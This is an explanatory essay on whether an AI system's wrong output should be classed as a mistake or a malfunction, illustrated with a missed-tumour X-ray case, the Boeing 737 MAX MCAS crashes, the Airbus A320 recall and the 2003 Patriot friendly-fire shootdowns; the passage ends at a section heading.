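# Whether an AI System's Wrong Output Should Be Treated as a Mistake or a Malfunction

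## What makes a wrong output a mistake or a malfunction

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a wrong output, such as a chatbot's false answer or a scan-reading program's failure to detect a disease, people can call it a mistake or a malfunction. If they call it a mistake, as they would if a doctor had misread the scan, they treat it as an error of judgment and ask whether it was reasonable given the information available. If they call it a malfunction, as they would if a thermometer showed 30 degrees in a freezer, they treat it as an equipment fault. They then ask whether the system departed from its intended function or from its specification, the written statement of what it must do and how often it may be wrong.

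Whether a wrong output is called a mistake or a malfunction affects who pays for the harm, whether somebody has to report the event to a regulator, and what, if anything, gets repaired afterwards. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers all made similar distinctions before AI products came on the market, but their distinctions do not fully match.

### One missed tumour, four cases

A hospital program marks a chest X-ray as normal. A year later, a second scan shows a tumour, and radiologists find that it was already visible in the first image. The output was wrong, but that doesn't settle whether the program departed from its specification, or whether "normal" was a reasonable reading that a competent radiologist might have given. The answers to these two questions are independent, so there are four possible cases.

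| | "Normal" was a reasonable reading | "Normal" was an unreasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Program within its specification** | A tumour behind the heart that any radiologist would have missed | A plain tumour of a kind that the makers knew the program tended to miss |
| **Program outside its specification** | A faulty unit, but an image so murky that "normal" was defensible anyway | A unit with corrupted memory that passes over a plain tumour |

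Few people would object to calling the corrupted memory case a malfunction. Damaged bits altered the numbers in the calculation, the same program on the next workstation finds the tumour at once, and a technician replaces the part. The case of the tumour behind the heart is nearly as easy to classify. A technician would find nothing to replace, so if the event needs a label at all, it is an excusable mistake.

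The case of the faulty unit that gave a defensible answer matters when someone claims compensation. The unit needs repair, and the maintenance log should record a malfunction. But an intact unit would probably also have called the murky image normal, so the patient would struggle to show that the fault caused the harm.

That leaves the plain tumour, and this is the cell people argue over. Say the manual warns of poor results at the very top of the lungs, where the collarbones cross the image. The hardware is sound and the software behaves just as it did in testing. The maker can truthfully reply that the product met its specification. The patient can just as truthfully reply that any trainee would have seen the tumour. (Engineers of automated vehicles call such a limit a functional insufficiency: the system cannot perceive or decide something it needs to, and harm follows although nothing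 has broken.)

Part of the trouble is that the phrase "on the information available" is ambiguous. The tumour was in the image, so the output was unreasonable by comparison with a radiologist looking at the same image. But if hardly any of the program's training images showed tumours in that spot, "normal" may have been the best answer it could give based on its training. The word "reasonable" doesn't settle which comparison is right, and the two can give very different results. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) describes a widely cited experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a panda in ways too small for people to see. An otherwise good image classifier, no part of which had broken, then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, an error no person would make.

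### Broken machines and false conclusions

The mathematician Alan Turing drew a related distinction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to people who held that machines cannot make mistakes. He thought they had confused two kinds of error. "Errors of functioning" happen when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave otherwise than its designers intended. "Errors of conclusion" can arise only when people attach a meaning to the output. A machine that types a false equation has made an error of conclusion even if every circuit works, and Turing's extreme example was a machine that only types 0 = 1. Turing accepted that machines never make mistakes in the sense that the abstract machines philosophers like to discuss, which are mathematical objects, are by definition incapable of errors of functioning.

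Turing's milder example, which matters more for AI, is a machine that draws conclusions by induction, generalising from known cases to new ones. He wrote that we must expect such a method to go wrong occasionally. Most English children, he noted, decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. They decide this because their sample is too small, not because anything is the matter with them. A program that has learned to read X-rays from labelled images also works by induction, so on Turing's argument an occasional miss is a normal result of the method.

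Turing's terms distinguish the unit with corrupted memory from machines in working order, but not the missed hidden tumour from the missed plain one, because both misses are errors of conclusion. They therefore don't settle the disputed case. Turing's paper also shows that a wrong output can meet the specification. In a sample conversation early in the paper, someone asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and receives the answer 105621 after about 30 seconds. The correct sum is 105721. Turing had in mind a machine built to pass for a human being, and the designers of such a machine would want it to make errors of this kind.

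Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argued in *On malfunctioning software* that a copy of a program cannot malfunction. One screwdriver can be made with a bad tip, or wear out, while others of the same model still work, but copies of a program do not differ in this way. Each copy does what the design specifies, so an unwelcome result comes from either the design or the hardware. On this view, corrupted memory is a malfunction, while a tumour missed without any hardware fault is the result of a design error that people made, perhaps years earlier.

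Buda and colleagues report an objection to this view (Primiero is an author of both papers). The objection is that the view assigns too much responsibility to engineers because it assumes that a program is self-contained and that its engineers control it completely, and neither is true of software that many people build, combine and run. Buda and colleagues agree about these assumptions but find the objection incomplete, since in practice it tends to move the blame from one group of engineers to another. They propose that users' needs, as well as the designers' specification, should help determine what counts as correct.

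### Fault, error and failure; slip and mistake

Reliability engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures, which ordinary speech covers with one word. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a widely used 2004 scheme by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, arranges them in a chain. The fault is the cause, the error is the wrong internal state it produces, and the failure is the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. In the workstation with bad memory, the damaged chip is the fault, the wrong number stored in it is the error, and the word "normal" on the screen is the failure. If the program never reads the damaged location, the fault stays dormant and no patient is harmed.

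The classification then depends on what "correct service" means. Avižienis and colleagues tie it to the system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do, and treat the written specification as a description of that function which may itself be faulty. A system can therefore follow its specification exactly and still fail. They accept that, under this definition, people may recognise a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and that failures "can be subjective and disputable". The plain missed tumour is a failure by their definition, but not by one of the three listed in SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, an entry in an online guide to systems engineering. That definition, from the professional society INCOSE, counts only cases where an item does not perform as its specification requires.

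Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives a reason not to rely much on the narrower definition. She argues that safety engineering has to deal with the harm a system can do while meeting its specification, and that AI developers who equate safety with doing what the makers intended have skipped that work. She also distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic software failures, which have a definite cause that only a change to the design, documentation or the like can remove. Replacing the memory chip fixes the corrupted workstation, but the program will still tend to miss the plain tumour on every workstation in every hospital that bought it.

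The words "fault" and "error" are no more settled than "failure". Khlaaf notes that their meanings vary across standards, and she adopts an international software vocabulary in which an error, such as a programmer's wrong action, then shows up in the software as a fault. That reverses the order in Avižienis's chain. Electropedia's *error* (2024), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one, which makes the wrong output itself the error. This definition doesn't settle whether to judge the X-ray output against the truth or the specification, because the true value is "tumour" but the specification allows the program to miss some tumours. Electropedia's *fault* (2015) describes a fault as an inability to perform that results from a failure,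 whereas Avižienis and colleagues describe failures as resulting from faults. The word "fault" in an accident report may therefore refer to either a cause or a consequence of a failure.

Psychologists have a separate pair of terms for human error, and everyday talk of an AI system's "mistakes" borrows from that vocabulary. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, sorted errors by intention. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he explains a slip as a sound plan that is not carried out as intended, as when a physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is inadequate, as when a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney trouble. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces an older definition of his, which places mistakes in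 the judgment or inference a person uses to choose a goal or the means to it.

A missed tumour is hard to classify as a slip or a mistake, which undermines any attempt to pair slips with Turing's errors of functioning and mistakes with his errors of conclusion. Reason classes failures to detect a problem as slips and lapses, and lists conditions that make them more likely, such as an interruption, tiredness, or another defect nearby that draws the eye. But in a patient-safety test in *Integrating patient safety education into early medical education*, the correct answer for a physician who misreads a radiograph was "mistake", which 78 percent of those tested chose the first time and 87 percent the second. Perhaps both classifications are right, but for different physicians. A physician who never notices the tumour's shadow has slipped, while one who notices it but takes it for an old scar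 has made a mistake. If a program's only output is the word "normal", there may be no way to tell which physician it resembles, or whether the comparison makes sense.

Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume a huge blunder caused a patient's death when the cause was a common slip. Whichever vocabulary one prefers, the severity of the harm is no evidence of what kind of error occurred.

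### When the specification is an error rate

With older software, it was usually clear what would count as a departure from the specification. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a short program that computes factorials, the product of all the whole numbers up to a given one. The specification fixes the right output for every permitted input, so if the program returns 119 for 5 instead of 120, something has gone wrong in the code or in the system running it. Nobody can write a specification like that for reading chest X-rays, because nobody can state the rule for deciding from the pixels whether an image shows a tumour. Developers instead collect images labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure fits a rule to them.

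Buda and colleagues conclude that a trained model lacks a proper functional specification, since its behavior emerges from training. They would have investigators examine the training images, the training procedure and the resulting model together. A dialogue in *Miscomputation in software* (2017) raises the same difficulty. One speaker suggests that Google Translate, in producing a wrong output, followed the specification of its learning algorithms. The other replies that this could be so if the specification was to run a certain algorithm on text scraped from the Ukrainian internet, but doubts that it was. That doubt seems justified, because if the training recipe is the whole specification, no output of a properly trained model can depart from it, however absurd, and so none can count as a malfunction.

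A maker can specify an error rate, the share of cases in which the output is wrong. Suppose the specification promises that an X-ray program will miss no more than 10 tumours in every 100. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, the program may then miss 100 and still meet its specification. None of those 100 wrong outputs is a breach on its own. Only a run of cases long enough to distinguish a raised error rate from bad luck could show a breach. Avižienis and colleagues call such a breach a dependability failure, which occurs when a system's failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, apply the word "failure" to a single incorrect classification, and treat poor training data or a flawed model design as a possible fault behind it. By their definition, the X-ray program has failed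 100 times even though it meets its specification.

Could the rate be zero? Buda and colleagues say that errors of prediction are inevitable and offer several reasons, of unequal strength. They begin with the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all classification methods perform equally well when one averages over every possible dataset. That average includes datasets unlike anything a hospital will ever see, so it tells us little about X-rays. Their other reasons are better. They write the truth about a case as

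Y = F(X) + ε

where X is the image, Y is whether the patient has a tumour, F is the part of the answer that depends on the image, and ε is the influence of everything the image does not record. Training yields only an approximation to F, because the examples are limited. And even a program with F exactly right would sometimes be wrong because of ε: two patients can have X-rays that look the same in every respect, and one of them is ill.

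These two sources of error fall in different cells of the table. Misses caused by ε belong with the tumour behind the heart, since no reader of the image could have avoided them. More or better training images might have prevented misses caused by the gap between the learned rule and F, such as the plain tumour at the top of the lung. An error rate combines both kinds in a single number.

An overall success rate can hide failures on particular kinds of cases. If 20 of 1,000 tumours are of a rare kind, a program that finds 902 of the 980 common ones and none of the rare ones still meets a claimed rate of 90 percent. Two programs with the same overall score can also contradict each other about a particular patient, an effect Buda and colleagues call predictive multiplicity. A rate measured in testing may also not hold in the clinic. Buda and colleagues describe a classifier for telling wolves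 from dogs that performed well but relied on the background, because its training pictures often showed wolves against snow. Khlaaf wants AI developers to state the operating conditions for which a system is designed, as makers of automated vehicles do, because without them nobody can say what a performance figure measures.

People also choose the acceptable rate, and sometimes change it. A planned replacement for the United States air traffic control systems was first limited to 3 seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 raised the limit to 5 minutes. With the same equipment, one minute of outage in a year would have breached the old limit but met the new one. Avižienis and colleagues cite the original figure as an example of a requirement set too high without good reason, so the change may well have been sensible. Still, a company that writes its own specification has some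 say over how often its product can malfunction.

### Negligence, strict liability and design defect

When a patient sues, a court has to decide who should pay, and neither "mistake" nor "malfunction" is quite the legal test. The maker, the hospital or the doctor can be negligent, meaning legally at fault for failing to take reasonable care, but the program cannot. The court compares what they did with the standard of care, which is the level of care and skill legally required of a person or business in that role. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, a policy brief about US law, describes a hypothetical program that reads MRI scans well at high resolution but unreliably at low resolution. If the maker sells it without saying so and a patient with a low-resolution scan receives a wrong diagnosis, the patient could allege negligence and failure to warn. This is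 close to asking whether the output was reasonable, except that the court judges people's conduct. A company may have been careful even if its program makes a glaring error, or careless even if the program's only miss was a tumour no radiologist would have found.

Under strict liability, a maker is responsible for harm from a defective product however careful it was, because consumers have a right to expect safe products. According to Brookings, the injured person does not have to identify where in design or manufacture the defect arose. This is the branch of law closest to the idea of a malfunction, and it suits the corrupted memory well. It is harder to apply to an error rate. The product must still be defective, and it is not obvious what a hospital has a right to expect when a program sold on the promise of finding 90 tumours in 100 misses one of the other ten.

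A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, present even when every unit works as designed. In a manufacturing defect, the product departs from its design. Brookings gives the example of an MRI program that was supposed to learn from radiologists' corrections, but the maker forgot to build that feature. Courts in the United States have long judged designs by a risk-utility test, considering whether another design could have reduced the danger without making the product less useful or needlessly more expensive. Cases in the disputed cell of the table are usually treated as design defects, since a maker cannot answer a claim about the design by showing that the program followed it. The brief also argues that a company should not escape liability by blaming the algorithm or the data, because the program's decisions trace back to choices that companies made. For the tumour at the top of the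 lung, the argument would be about whether the makers could have trained the program on more images of such tumours, what that would have cost, and how many tumours elsewhere in the chest the retrained program would have missed instead.

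## Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320 recall

The flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the computers in the Airbus A320 recall of November 2025 followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Neither system used AI or learned from data. They are useful comparisons because aviation has the oldest rules for separating crew errors from equipment faults. The Boeing software is especially instructive because it contributed to both crashes while working as its engineers had designed it.

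### A failed sensor and software that worked

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle grows too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing's tests showed that the 737 MAX's engines, which are larger than those on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up when the angle was already high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian government's inquiry into the first crash, Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX handle enough like its predecessor for pilots to switch without simulator training.

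The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but doesn't regulate. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS originally worked. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again 5 seconds after they used the switches.

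The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, and two flight computers that alternated from flight to flight. MCAS used only the sensor on the active computer's side. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times Boeing's original limit of 0.6. KNKT calculated that two activations without correction would move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit, since it could travel only 4.2 degrees in that direction.

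On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Mechanics had recently fitted the left sensor, which a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated. Soon after take-off from Jakarta, once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down, doing so more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept correcting with the switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. That aircraft crashed near Ejere, killing all 157 people on board.

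The Lion Air sensor malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because its reading was 20 degrees out and did not meet its specification. MCAS, however, did what its design required when it received a high reading with the flaps up and moved the stabiliser. The design itself was defective, because the software had no way of checking one sensor against the other.

There is some disagreement about what MCAS's design required. In June 2016, a Boeing employee who represented the regulator's interests inside the company asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty. An engineer replied that "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, includes the exchange and also argues that MCAS failed to meet Boeing's own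 design requirements. MCAS departed from its specification if that means what the engineers believed they had built, but followed it exactly if it means the logic they actually put in the flight computers.

Another piece of software on the Lion Air aircraft did depart from its specification, but it drew much less attention. Boeing had told regulators that every MAX would display an alert when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a programming error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional indicator, and less than 20 percent of the fleet had one. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. The missing alert didn't move the stabiliser, but KNKT concluded that a working one would have directed mechanics to a check that exposed the bad sensor.

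### The seconds allowed for the crew

Boeing's engineers had considered the hazard of MCAS moving the stabiliser when it shouldn't. They classed it as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because they expected pilots to deal with it. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, they assumed that a crew would respond within 3 seconds. (The House committee gives 4 seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react.) They also assumed that if the movement continued, the crew would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a failure that 737 pilots already knew about. The crew would then follow a memorised procedure, disconnecting the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches and moving the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

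Boeing tested an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, but the test left out most of what made the real event confusing. On the real flights, the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the pilot's control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots got none of these warnings, because engineers moved the stabiliser without simulating a failed sensor. KNKT also found that the test used the old limit of 0.6 degrees, and that it left out repeated activations because Boeing's pilots and engineers had judged these no worse than a single one.

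The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column less than 2 seconds after MCAS first activated, but he was responding to the growing force on the column and didn't identify the cause. The event didn't look much like the failure he would have trained for, because a runaway stabiliser moves continuously and this one stopped and started. A different Lion Air crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on the previous flight. They used the cutout switches, but only after 12 activations and 3 minutes 40 seconds, and landed safely.

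Boeing already had some evidence against its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. In a simulator in late 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the event noted in at least six internal Boeing documents, but Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. The test makes it hard to treat 3 or 4 seconds as a safe figure for pilots who had never heard of MCAS, although one slow response doesn't establish how a typical crew would perform.

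The "major" rating also set how often the failure could acceptably happen. KNKT puts the limit at once in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure and once in 10 million for a hazardous one. It estimated that a sensor failed about once in a million flight hours, based on the Lion Air failure and the hours the young MAX fleet had flown. That rate is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one. However, the estimate rests on a single failure, and Boeing's figures for the wider 737 fleet, 25 stick-shaker activations in more than 240 million flight hours, give a much lower rate, close to the limit for a hazardous failure. Still, a "hazardous" rating would have required Boeing to trace how single failures could lead to disaster, which KNKT thinks should have ruled out reliance on one sensor.

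KNKT listed nine contributing factors in chronological order and declined to rank them. Five concern the design, its certification, the missing alert and the lack of guidance for pilots. Two concern the repair and installation of the sensor, and one concerns the incomplete maintenance log from the previous flight. The last concerns how the crew handled the alerts, the repeated activations and the radio calls. KNKT also noted that the first officer took minutes to find a checklist whose first steps he should have known by heart, and that trainers had already recorded his difficulty with handling the aircraft. The second factor most complicates any simple label, because Boeing's reliance on a single sensor "met all certification requirements".

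The NTSB's September 2019 report focused on assumptions about how pilots would respond to failures. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts on pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including re-examining the same assumptions on other airliners and developing better ways to test pilots' responses. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. This limit was useful because investigators who first had to decide whether the crews made a mistake might have spent less effort on why Boeing and the FAA expected them not to.

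### Between the crashes

Koenig and Krisher reported for the Associated Press in *Safety board* that Boeing maintained the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. That view shaped the first response to the Lion Air crash. On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both referred crews to the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser without naming MCAS. Most MAX pilots didn't know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's approval.

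The FAA's draft directive had mentioned MCAS. Stephen Dickson, the FAA administrator, later explained that officials removed the name because an unfamiliar term might confuse a crew in an emergency, when recognising a runaway stabiliser mattered more than troubleshooting MCAS. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told the House committee that the directive left pilots without an adequate understanding of MCAS, and that the effects of MCAS looked significantly different from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. Dickson's concern had some merit, since a pilot in a dive has little use for a detailed explanation of a system, but Endsley's objection fits the evidence from the earlier Lion Air flight better. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for more information.

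At a meeting with American Airlines pilots later that month, a Boeing official rejected the criticism that a single failure could defeat MCAS. The software "function and trained pilot are part of the system", he said, so the pilot was the backup. On this view, the assumed response time is a specification that the pilot has to meet. But the pilots had never seen it, and one of their representatives complained that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

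In December 2018, FAA staff predicted that if MCAS was left unchanged, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or about one every two years for 30 years. They expected the fleet to grow to 4,800 aircraft. Their estimate accounted for the emergency directive and assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly, within 10 seconds according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while it waited for a software repair, which it expected by July 2019.

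A rough calculation shows how much the risk estimate depended on the assumption that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, with fewer than 400 MAX jets then in service, the chance of another crash in the seven months before the expected repair was at most about 1 in 40. If half of all crews had failed to respond correctly, a second crash in that period would have been more likely than not. Only two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. Neither had seen the directive, so their record was a poor guide to how later crews would do, but it gave little support to a failure rate of 1 in 100.

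The Ethiopian crew flew four months after the directive. According to the flight data in the NTSB report, they discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The data suggest that about half a minute before impact, the switches were no longer in the cutout position, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Under the directive, crews were supposed to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight, so this could be considered a crew error. But the data also show that a crew could identify the right procedure and still be in serious trouble.

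The early emphasis on the crew delayed the grounding and any serious training, but not the start of the repair. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that work on the software began immediately after the first crash. In January 2019, Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS only from written material. It also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash. Under Boeing's planned changes, MCAS would compare both sensors and stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It would activate only once each time the angle of attack rose, and pilots could always overcome it by pulling on the column.

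Regulators acted more readily against the plain malfunction than against the design. On the day Indonesia published its report, the FAA revoked the certificate of Xtra Aerospace, the shop that had miscalibrated the sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The FAA's review of MCAS in early 2019 had found no breach of its rules by Boeing. The House committee's staff concluded that the rules need repair if an aircraft can comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

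### The Airbus A320 recall

On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls" on its A320 family of jets. It reached this conclusion after analysing a recent flight, reportedly a JetBlue service in October on which the nose dropped without a command from the crew. The suspect part was the Elevator Aileron Computer, which helps turn the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces.

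The A320 case resembles the X-ray workstation with corrupted memory. Radiation may have changed a stored value, and the aircraft moved in a way that neither the pilots nor the designers intended.

The recall covered about 6,000 jets, more than half of the global A320 fleet, according to Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required airlines to replace certain versions of the computer before the next flight, AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025) reported. About two-thirds of the aircraft needed only a return to an earlier version of the software, according to industry sources quoted in Briefly's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after recent mid-air incident*. By the following Monday, Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to modify, according to The Nation Thailand's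 *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*.

The recall was probably fast partly because everyone agreed that the fault was a malfunction, which left little to argue about. But Airbus also had a remedy ready, whereas Boeing had to redesign MCAS, and the recall still came four weeks after the JetBlue flight. The scale of the recall also complicates the label, because the malfunction on one aircraft revealed something closer to a design defect in much of the fleet. If radiation had only damaged one computer, replacing that computer would have been enough. Airbus had to modify thousands of aircraft because they shared a weakness, and the return to older software suggests that the weakness lay partly in the newer version.

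### Where a report goes

Aviation separates safety investigations from findings of fault. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains, governs investigations of accidents and serious incidents. It makes prevention their only purpose and excludes apportioning blame or liability. An inquiry with these limits is a no-blame investigation. KNKT states at the front of its Lion Air report that "in no case is it intended to imply blame or liability", and warns that readers who use the report for other purposes may be misled. KNKT could therefore list a miscalibrated sensor, a design decision and the crew's poor coordination together, without having to choose one as the reason for the crash.

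Somebody must recognise an event as serious before such an investigation can begin. KNKT concluded that the Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash was a serious incident that it should have investigated. The captain reported to the airline that speed and altitude readings disagreed, which looked like instrument faults. He didn't mention the stick shaker, the cutout switches, the difficulty in controlling the aircraft or the behaviour of the stabiliser, which he didn't understand. The duty manager took the report for an everyday technical problem. The maintenance log was similarly incomplete, so an engineer flushed the air-pressure lines, tested the system and released the aircraft.

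In the United States, a separate regulation, 14 CFR 21.3, requires manufacturers to report "failures, malfunctions, and defects" in their products to the FAA when these have led to any of the dangerous occurrences it lists, such as flight-control problems that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. The report is generally due within 24 hours of establishing that such an occurrence has happened. Manufacturers need not report a problem that they determine resulted from improper maintenance or use, so a manufacturer's own finding of user error can remove its duty to report.

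People can report their own errors through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with FAA funding. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send in confidential reports, and NASA removes identifying details. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes, and someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system is based on the idea that people will admit errors if it is safe to do so. People can also use it to report equipment problems. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA arranged for its administrator to receive pilots' complaints from the system regularly after members of Congress pressed the agency at a hearing in December 2019.

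A learned system's misjudgment has no obvious place among these channels. Suppose a camera system, trained on images of airports, marks the runway for pilots as they approach. Its specification allows it to mark the wrong strip once in 10,000 approaches. In clear weather, it marks a taxiway, but the pilot notices and lands safely on the runway. With no accident and no close call, an Annex 13 investigation is unlikely. The manufacturer could argue that there was no failure or malfunction to report, because the specification allows occasional errors. It could also argue that the wrong mark did not interfere with control of the aircraft, because the pilot ignored it. "Defect" might fit better, but a single wrong mark is weak evidence of one.

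The remaining channel is a confidential report to NASA. The pilot could send one, but nobody has to, and a pilot who noticed the error at once may not think it worth reporting. The promise of confidentiality does not help reveal the system's errors, because the system has no fear of punishment. Its recorded images and outputs would be more informative than the pilot's account, but they may be hard to match to an account with the identifying details removed. Checking whether the system errs only once in 10,000 approaches would mean collecting its harmless errors as well as its dangerous ones, which none of the three channels requires.

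### Certifying machine learning

Regulators have mainly asked what a manufacturer must show before a machine-learning system may fly. The established method for aircraft software is to write down requirements, trace the code to them and test that each one holds. This suits a program like MCAS, whose rules an engineer can read, although the MAX shows that the method cannot make up for poor requirements. It works less well for a trained model, which has no hand-written rules to trace to requirements.

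EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, with consultation running into February 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. In earlier guidance, EASA had asked developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and measure how well the trained model performs in them. For the runway camera, this evidence would at least show whether the manufacturer had promised that the system could handle a low sun or a wet taxiway.

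The FAA had not issued general rules for certifying machine learning by the start of 2026. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes starting with lower-risk uses and separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service. A system that keeps learning may no longer be the one the FAA approved. The roadmap also advises against personifying AI, so that responsibility remains with the people who design and use it. An engineer who follows that advice would not call the taxiway error the camera's mistake.

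## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects, a computer classifies each track, and launchers fire interceptor missiles at the ones classed as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three men aboard. Like the 737 MAX's flight-control software, the Patriot computer followed rules that people had programmed, but soldiers supervised it as it worked. Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, has described it as having "automated operations" that a person can override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

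### The Tornado

The battery that hit the Tornado was in Kuwait to protect ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot units had no general air defence role in the war, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. The computer recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to a friend-or-foe signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings.

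The Tornado met those criteria at 2:48 a.m. local time, as it began its descent to Ali Al Salem air base. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) describes this as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives towards the runway. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

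Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment exists to catch this kind of error. A ground unit sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working but got no reply from the Tornado, and nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes at the battery. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The Board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

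The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy thinks this relay was too slow to help. So the crew had to rely on the computer's classification, the missing IFF reply and their training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, as the rules of engagement allowed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from the classification to the Tornado's destruction at three minutes. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's path changed.

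### Self-defence or "system error"

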